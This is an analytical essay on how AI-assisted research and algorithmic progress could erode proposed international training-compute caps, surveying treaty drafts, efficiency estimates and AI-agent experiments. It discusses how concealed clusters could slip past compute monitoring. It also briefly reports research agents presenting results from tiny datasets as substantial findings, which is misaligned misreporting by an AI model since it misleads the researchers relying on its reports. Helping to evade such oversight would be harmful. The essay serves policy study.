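# How partial automation of AI research can erode an international training-compute cap

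## What a training-compute cap limits and what it leaves free

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation may be used to train a single AI model. Several groups have proposed one as the core of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI. The idea rests on the fact that, since about 2010, the most capable models have generally been the ones that took the most computation to train. Computation on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.

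A training-compute cap can become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A cap that keeps dangerous models out of reach in its first year may fail to do so by its fifth, even if every party obeys it. AI systems that do part of the research may make this happen sooner, and a cap on training doesn't restrict the use of existing systems.

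### What the cap counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. It differs from hardware speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A hundred such chips running for one week perform as many FLOP as one chip running for a hundred weeks, so a cap on training compute treats the two cases alike.

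Proposals differ on what counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a very large dataset. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has the widest definition. It includes data preparation and, for a small model trained on a larger one's output, the larger model's training. But it excludes trial models that developers discard "on the basis of human judgment", so much of the experimentation people do to find better methods isn't counted. Under that wording, trials would seem to count if an AI system chose which to discard.

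MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives timing as the main reason to count training operations rather than measure what models can do. Developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. They can estimate a run's compute beforehand from the planned architecture and the amount of data, and they have to do so anyway to budget for it. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a data-centre operator can see how many chips ran for how long without seeing the model.

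Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute rises. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates imperfectly with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that regulators should use compute thresholds as a first filter, then use tests of the finished model to decide what follows. A cap relies more heavily on compute, because it bans a training run based on that crude proxy alone. MIRI defends this on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and that testing a finished model is too late if nobody can contain it. Whether a hard cap looks reasonable depends mostly on how much weight one gives to that last possibility.

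The compute thresholds enacted so far determine which models face extra requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. Neither set a maximum size for training runs, and as of October 2026 no government is known to have adopted a cap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still treats a cap as an option that governments should keep open.

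### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification. Four of them name a ceiling: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global "pause button" for large training runs.

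| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no level given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The highest cap, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It would have been illegal under the lowest cap, while the highest would have allowed a run 250 times as large. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, so a run at the cap would cost roughly $700,000 under the lowest proposal and $700 million under the highest. Miotti's own figure has changed a lot; *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) started the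 ban at 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these on training limits, which it sets in tiers. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods from an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body may also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, including some above the 10^24 limit.

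By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights (the learned parameters) of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no authority could stop people from using these, so the draft keeps older models legal to run but bans further training of them above 10^23 FLOP.

### Effective compute

All these limits apply to the number of operations. What a developer gets for them depends on the training method as well, and a simple product captures this:

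E = A × C

Here C is raw training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per FLOP relative to a reference method (A = 1). Their product, E, is effective compute, the FLOP the reference method would need to train an equally capable model.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI ceiling. If A is measured relative to the methods behind that model, then once researchers have methods with A = 5, they can train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP. The cap would then allow a model that was out of reach when it took effect.

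A cap sets the largest legal C but doesn't limit A. Suppose models become dangerous when effective compute, A × C, reaches some level D. The cap then keeps legal training runs from producing dangerous models only while A stays below D divided by the cap. Nobody knows D, but D and the cap are fixed, while A has been growing by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates that Barnett cites.

The formula is a simplification because any single value for A is an average across tasks and run sizes. One method can have a different A for coding than for chemistry, and some improvements help more in large runs than in small ones. Heim and Koessler call effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

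Heim and Koessler also list resistance to evasion among the strengths of raw compute, because a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, provided the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. They regard better algorithms as natural progress, not evasion, which seems fair where a threshold only triggers paperwork. A ban changes the incentives, because when developers may not use more compute to get a stronger model, improving algorithms becomes the main legal way to get one.

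### Fewer operations or faster chips

Engineers use "efficiency" for two kinds of improvement, but only one erodes the cap. The first reaches the same capability with fewer operations, through a better architecture, a better optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) or better data, and so raises A. The second is code that keeps the chips busier, which saves time and hardware but doesn't change the number of operations in the run.

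Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their theoretical speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. If engineers raised that to three quarters, the run would finish in under five days, but it would still count as 10^22 FLOP and produce the same model. Storing numbers in fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second, but this doesn't reduce the count either, because the draft counts operations in the format used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher.

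Better use of chips does weaken another part of the agreement. The draft requires owners to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. It exempts smaller clusters, partly because they are slow. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but at three quarters they would need about 16 months. Faster code also lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines, and some of those experiments may reveal methods that raise A.

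### Why the cap leaves AI research assistants in place

Partial research automation means that AI systems do some of the tasks of AI research, such as writing code or running experiments, while people do or direct the rest. If such a system helps people find a better training method a few months sooner, A rises sooner and the cap erodes faster, even if the system cannot run a laboratory.

A cap on training does not restrict research assistance, which only requires running models that already exist. This is called inference, and the drafters want it to continue. Scher and colleagues see legitimate reasons to keep services like ChatGPT going, and treat supervised use of AI chips as a reward for joining the agreement. Barnett also permits inference on existing systems in the regime he analyses, and notes that this makes restraint politically easier.

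Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing AI research from other uses of a model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to inference. But they would not help inspectors tell one kind of inference from another, and a model redesigning an optimiser would probably look much like one answering customers. Scher and colleagues concede that checking for new training is much easier than checking that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. Aguirre's proposal also caps inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, but that is the speed of about 100,000 H100s.

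Because existing models would be grandfathered, the best research assistants on the first day of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling would be older models from larger runs, stronger than any that could then be legally trained. The draft would also allow developers to train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5 percent of what DeepSeek-R1 used. That may be enough for useful gains, because in 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of pre-training compute and reported that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers have since moved more compute into this stage, so the allowance may be more restrictive than those figures suggest, and inspectors would monitor any such run above 10^22 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, grandfathering matters less because new, larger runs could soon supply better assistants.

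The drafters know about this gap. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI substantially through inference. They add that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, because better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. Barnett goes further and classes any model that can substantially help to build a dangerous one as "catastrophically dangerous" itself.

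The case for letting old models keep running depends on how good they are at research when the cap takes effect. The August 2025 judgement covers the models of that time, and each year of delay adds stronger models to the grandfathered set. Partial automation also makes it hard to set a threshold. A coding tool that saves a researcher an hour a day is clearly not a catastrophe, and there may be no single release at which AI's contribution to research goes from helpful to substantial.

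### Two ways that erosion defeats a cap

Barnett distinguishes two problems that arise as A keeps rising. First, developers can legally train dangerous models in monitored data centres, using less compute than the threshold. Later, training such models takes so little compute that a small, unmonitored cluster is enough.

Suppose that, with the methods known when a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect, a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 (A = 10), a developer can train the model without exceeding the cap, even under inspection. At A = 1,000, the model needs only 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can deliver in about a week. Under the MIRI draft, a person may own that many chips without monitoring and need not report a run of that size.

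Someone willing to break the rules could produce the dangerous model before A reaches 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling that resembles a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those 100 chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about four months. In the example above, a hidden container could therefore produce the dangerous model at A = 10, the same level at which a legal data centre could. The detection limit is uncertain, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, because it rests on one analysis of public data and intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites.

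If training runs fall below the threshold at sites that inspectors already monitor, governments can lower the threshold to cover them. That does little about a cluster that nobody has found. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model, and he expects that control through compute would be infeasible by then.

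## How fast the same compute buys more capability

The faster algorithmic efficiency, A, grows, the sooner better methods defeat a cap. Researchers call this growth algorithmic progress and usually state it as a yearly factor. If the factor is 3, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute needed a year earlier. Published estimates of the factor range from about 1.5 to 60. They differ partly because the underlying data are poor and partly because they measure different things, only some of which a cap would stop.

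### The first estimate for language models

The best-known figure is a factor of about 3 a year, which the MIRI draft also uses. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), and the method starts from a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/T^β

The loss is the model's error when it predicts text, N is its number of parameters, and T is the amount of text it learns from. L₀ is the error that remains however large the model grows, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × T.

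Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced the parameter count N and the amount of training data T with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time, so the equation treats a 2023 model like an older model with more parameters and more data. They fitted the equation to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or about 22,000 over the whole period.

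This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the lead author, admits in a 2026 review for the research institute Epoch AI that this assumption could have made the result much too high or too low. The critic Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

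### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer estimates use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores are closer to what people want from a model than prediction error is, and they reflect some of the training done after pre-training. But a single benchmark is often useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly every question correctly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then related each model's capability S to its training compute C:

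S = k × ln C + b

The slope k is how much capability, S, increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same S with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. They had only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The slope, k, averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

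The weakest part of the estimate is k, the slope that measures how much capability rises with compute. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement that researchers observe. The Llama 3.1 family has a low slope and gives a factor of 20, while Llama 2 gives 4. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates more directly how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and used its slope as the rate. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute requirement fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. Scher forecast a factor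 of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can distort it. One capability level in Scher's data gave a factor of about 30,000. In a more extreme example from Ho's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of more than 200 million (5^12) in a year.

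Ho's best guess after comparing the studies is a factor of 10 a year, including post-training. A simple comparison of two models suggests a lower factor, which Ho calculates as 2 to 5 a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Uncertainty |
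|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Another widely quoted factor of 3 measures how fast the cost of using a model falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running models from April 2024 to late 2025. For the best-value models, the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, where competition should keep prices close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3. Developers can make a model cheap to run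 by training a small one for longer, which takes more training compute, so the result is only weak evidence about A.

### What counts as progress

Most of these estimates count as algorithmic progress any improvement that the compute of the final training run doesn't explain. This includes gains that don't come from better algorithms, and some that aren't progress at all. Developers can tune a model for particular tests, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Both raise scores more than they improve the model's performance on other work. Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction, because models that improve on benchmarks also tend to improve somewhat elsewhere.

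Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, perform better but need more computation per use. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Under a cap on training compute, developers could keep this gain and let models work longer on each question. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of improvement for post-training as a whole, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

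Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the capability gains that added compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. Now they filter and mix their data carefully, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data.

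For *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per run. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the rate in the 2024 estimate.

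A cap wouldn't stop this kind of progress, since choosing better text doesn't add operations to the training run. But it may help less at the size of a capped run. Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough capacity to learn even from mediocre text, so careful selection helps them less than it helps small ones. Most of the collections they tested were also selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. They did not test text written by other models.

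Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, makes it harder to measure how much capability a given amount of compute produces. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with about 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as training-compute estimates usually do, so distilled models look extremely efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they knew of for this reason, but companies don't always disclose distillation.

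Under the MIRI draft, a developer could use a grandfathered model as the teacher without counting the compute used to train that model, if inspectors approved the method. Aguirre's broader counting rule would remove most of that advantage.

### Improvements that grow with the size of the run

Part of the measured progress may come from the growth of training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the type of neural network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying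 the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly duplicate one another. Including published estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76.

Much larger gains appeared when they compared models of different sizes. They trained LSTMs and Transformers, the architecture that replaced the LSTM and that most language models now use. In both cases, the loss above the unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute:

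- LSTM: proportional to C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: proportional to C^(−0.093)

With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

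Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement of this kind, a 2022 correction to the standard recipe for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. It gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain they can explain. Other changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope.

A scale-dependent improvement can look like steady progress even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Once training runs reached the cap, this apparent progress would end, and A could grow only through methods that work better at the capped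 size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to compare efficiency gains under growing and constant compute. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400, or about 3.3 times per year. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen by a factor of 155, or about 1.9 times per year, and most of that gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Tillman concludes that a hard cap would hold better than the usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain suggests.

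Ho accepts that scale-dependence matters but doubts the numbers. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the paper extrapolates its curves across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slopes change the result substantially. The paper's latest revision puts the total gain at 3,360, down from more than 20,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

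Ho's other objection is that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependence can't easily explain that, but better data can. The results are also hard to apply to a cap, because the lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, is a million times larger than the largest run in the experiments. Developers at that ceiling would already have the full advantage that the Transformer offers at that scale, and would lose only the further advantage that comes with larger runs.

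### Progress since the Transformer

The switch to Transformers is over, so the rate that matters for a cap is how fast methods have improved since then. Dividing Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold by the 352-fold gain from the switch gives a rough estimate of 9.5-fold from 2017 to 2023 at a constant 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1.5-fold a year. This excludes gains from better data and post-training. The estimate may be too low, because it includes only a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use just part of the network for each piece of text. Tillman cites two studies that put the mixture-of-experts gain at 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales.

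Byrnes (2026), in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)*, reaches a similar figure. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have added up to perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This is hardly independent confirmation, since he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, and he stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models. But his breakdown helps to separate progress that erodes a cap from progress that doesn't. He treats four other kinds of improvement separately:

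- Methods that let a model handle longer texts
- Code that uses the hardware better
- Better data, including distillation
- Changes such as reasoning that he doesn't think fit a single measure of efficiency

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of it 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

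Byrnes uses the same distinction to question a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress was running at about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that part of this comes from engineers keeping chips busy as clusters grow, which doesn't raise A.

One reader of the essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser that the reader thought was worth a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers innovations only up to the middle of 2023. After this and similar comments, Byrnes raised his estimate to 10, from a range of 3 to 5.

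The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on one benchmark as two openly published model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. No published algorithm explained the gap, which could mean that companies keep valuable methods secret. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the gap equally well.

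I think a stronger objection than either of these is that the low estimates since 2017 cover only pre-training. A smaller model with good post-training can match a larger one without it, so post-training also saves training compute, even if nobody can put a single number on the saving. For a cap, this saving matters as much as one from a better optimiser, so total progress must be faster than those estimates by an unknown amount.

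### Catching up and passing the frontier

Matching a capability that an earlier model has is easier than reaching one that no model has. The developer knows the capability is possible, can often copy published methods, and can train on the earlier model's output. Scher's factor of 16 to 60 describes this kind of catching up. It doesn't show how quickly researchers could surpass the best existing models without more compute.

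Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but doesn't make a higher level reachable. Byrnes believes it also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. A reader objected that distillation should bring a single gain, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that small models keep getting better because the models that teach them do. If he is right, this source of progress would slow once a cap stopped developers from training better teachers.

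When a cap is below the compute used to train existing models, developers under the cap have to match those models before they can surpass them. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need methods about four times as efficient as those behind DeepSeek-R1 to train its equal. At Scher's rates, that gain would take well under a year. More developers could then train a model that capable, but it would add little to what people could already do while DeepSeek-R1 stayed legal. If no existing model is dangerous enough to defeat the purpose of the cap, the important question is when a capped run could surpass all of them. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, developers might at first surpass the frontier simply by using more compute.

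Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, frontier capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 when compute grows as it has. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units, so a step of that size would take almost two years instead of one. Their calculation assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale. If they do depend on it, the step would take longer, though AI research assistants could shorten that time.

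The experiments on pre-training suggest slower progress, with yearly factors of about 1.2 to 1.6. Post-training is the main reason not to rely on figures that low. A model can learn without a stronger teacher by working on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tillman suspects that this works poorly in small models, but finds no conclusive evidence. If it does work poorly in them, the quickest legal way past the frontier might be to improve a large grandfathered model, which the MIRI draft allows with up to 10^23 FLOP, rather than train a new one under the cap. How much a developer could improve a model within that allowance depends on the efficiency of post-training, for which the public data are weakest.

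## How permitted AI systems find training efficiencies

Under a cap on training, researchers could keep using AI systems to search for better training methods. By 2026 such systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helping to run experiments there and at OpenAI. People still chose the research questions and decided which results were worth testing in a large training run. Whether this makes A grow much faster depends on whether AI systems can find methods that save operations as well as time, and on how much of the research still has to wait for people.

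### From an idea to a large training run

A researcher may suspect that a change to the optimiser would let a model reach the same loss with 10 percent fewer operations. Before a developer uses the change in an expensive run, someone has to code it, try it on small models, work out whether the gain is real and test it again at larger sizes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty such tasks and rates how much of each task AI systems do, from 0 (none) to 5 (all of it, with little or no human involvement). Epoch acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective.

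Humans still make most of the decisions about what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) categorized the output of the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and run code as they go. Researchers used agents more in every stage of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a more direct test of judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's answer was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, did better 51 percent of the time, and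 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

AI systems now do far more of the coding, as the researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) had expected. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. At OpenAI the change looks smaller on a stricter measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very-high-effort code on about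 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

Agents also start experiments, watch them and fix what breaks. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, when an engineer would normally have needed two to three days. OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more compute by then. The agents still needed help with longer jobs. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

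AI agents are weak at analysis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) watched agents use small, hand-made datasets to reject hypotheses and then present the results as substantial findings. An agent that did this while searching for training efficiencies could drop a good method after one poor trial.

A new method has to work at larger scale before a developer can rely on it. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), which covers optimisers for language models, warns that an optimiser found on small models may not carry over to full-scale training and needs careful checks at several sizes. People at OpenAI still decide what to scale up, and a fast coding agent doesn't make a long training run finish sooner.

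### Experiments in which AI systems improved training

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

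The factor of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with a person is more informative. But the score measures running time, and because the faster code has to pass the same checks, it probably trains much the same model with much the same arithmetic. The gain is therefore mostly in chip time, which leaves A unchanged. Anthropic ran the test itself and does not report a version with a large model.

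AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, applies the same principle to a wider range of problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. Kirgis and colleagues list improvements on mathematical and computing tasks among its reported results. Such a search can save training FLOP only if the test rewards using fewer FLOP, and many tests reward speed instead.

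Some evidence also suggests that language models search narrowly. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested them on low-level code for chips and on finding the best value of unknown functions. The models tended to take the nearest improvement, and did worse than older search algorithms on problems that required exploration. They also made less use of feedback when writing in an unfamiliar programming language. These results fit a system that is very good at applying known tricks, which may be enough to speed up badly written code but not to find a better optimiser.

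The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already worked on it for years. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight chips, and the fastest run wins. A run can be faster because a better optimiser reaches the loss with fewer operations or because better code performs the same operations in less time, and a record alone doesn't show which.

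METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had six models work on the speedrun with a compute budget of up to $10,000. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the training speed by 1 to 1.5 percent. People have made gains of about 1 percent for an estimated $2,500 each. METR calculated that agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget in the low thousands of dollars.

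Companies that build agents report better results. Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over training settings for the speedrun and says its agents beat its human baseline. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, claims a record for his own company's agent, which needs a starting program and a script that scores each attempt. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained to propose changes while a second model writes the code. In the same time, that agent reached a lower loss than one trained in the ordinary way, but the comparison doesn't show how either would do against people. METR's result deserves more weight than the companies' claims because METR had no agent of its own to promote.

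All these runs use very little compute. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce 19 records from the contest, allows an hour per attempt. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, eight H100s perform about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in an hour. To help at the lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, a method found this way would have to keep its advantage when compute increases more than 30,000-fold.

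Other projects look for improvements that would raise A more directly. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) rewards an agent for reducing the prediction error of a small model on a single chip, using the nanochat code that Byrnes also discusses. The agent edits the training code, learns from the result and abandons unpromising trials early. The paper claims that the agent beat human experts and was still improving after a week, though only on this one small benchmark. *OPTScientist* (2026) searches for better optimisers for language-model training. One agent proposes a hypothesis, a second turns it into a formula, a third tests it and a fourth scores the result. The agents have to write in a small language made for optimisers instead of editing code freely, which prevents many errors but probably also excludes some good ideas.

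*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) had AI agents search for better variants of GRPO, a common post-training algorithm that uses trial and error to teach models to reason. The agents proposed variants, tested them and chose the next ones based on the results. Some variants outperformed the original, though the evidence comes mostly from mathematics problems and a limited range of models. If the gains hold elsewhere, developers could improve a grandfathered model further within the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for this.

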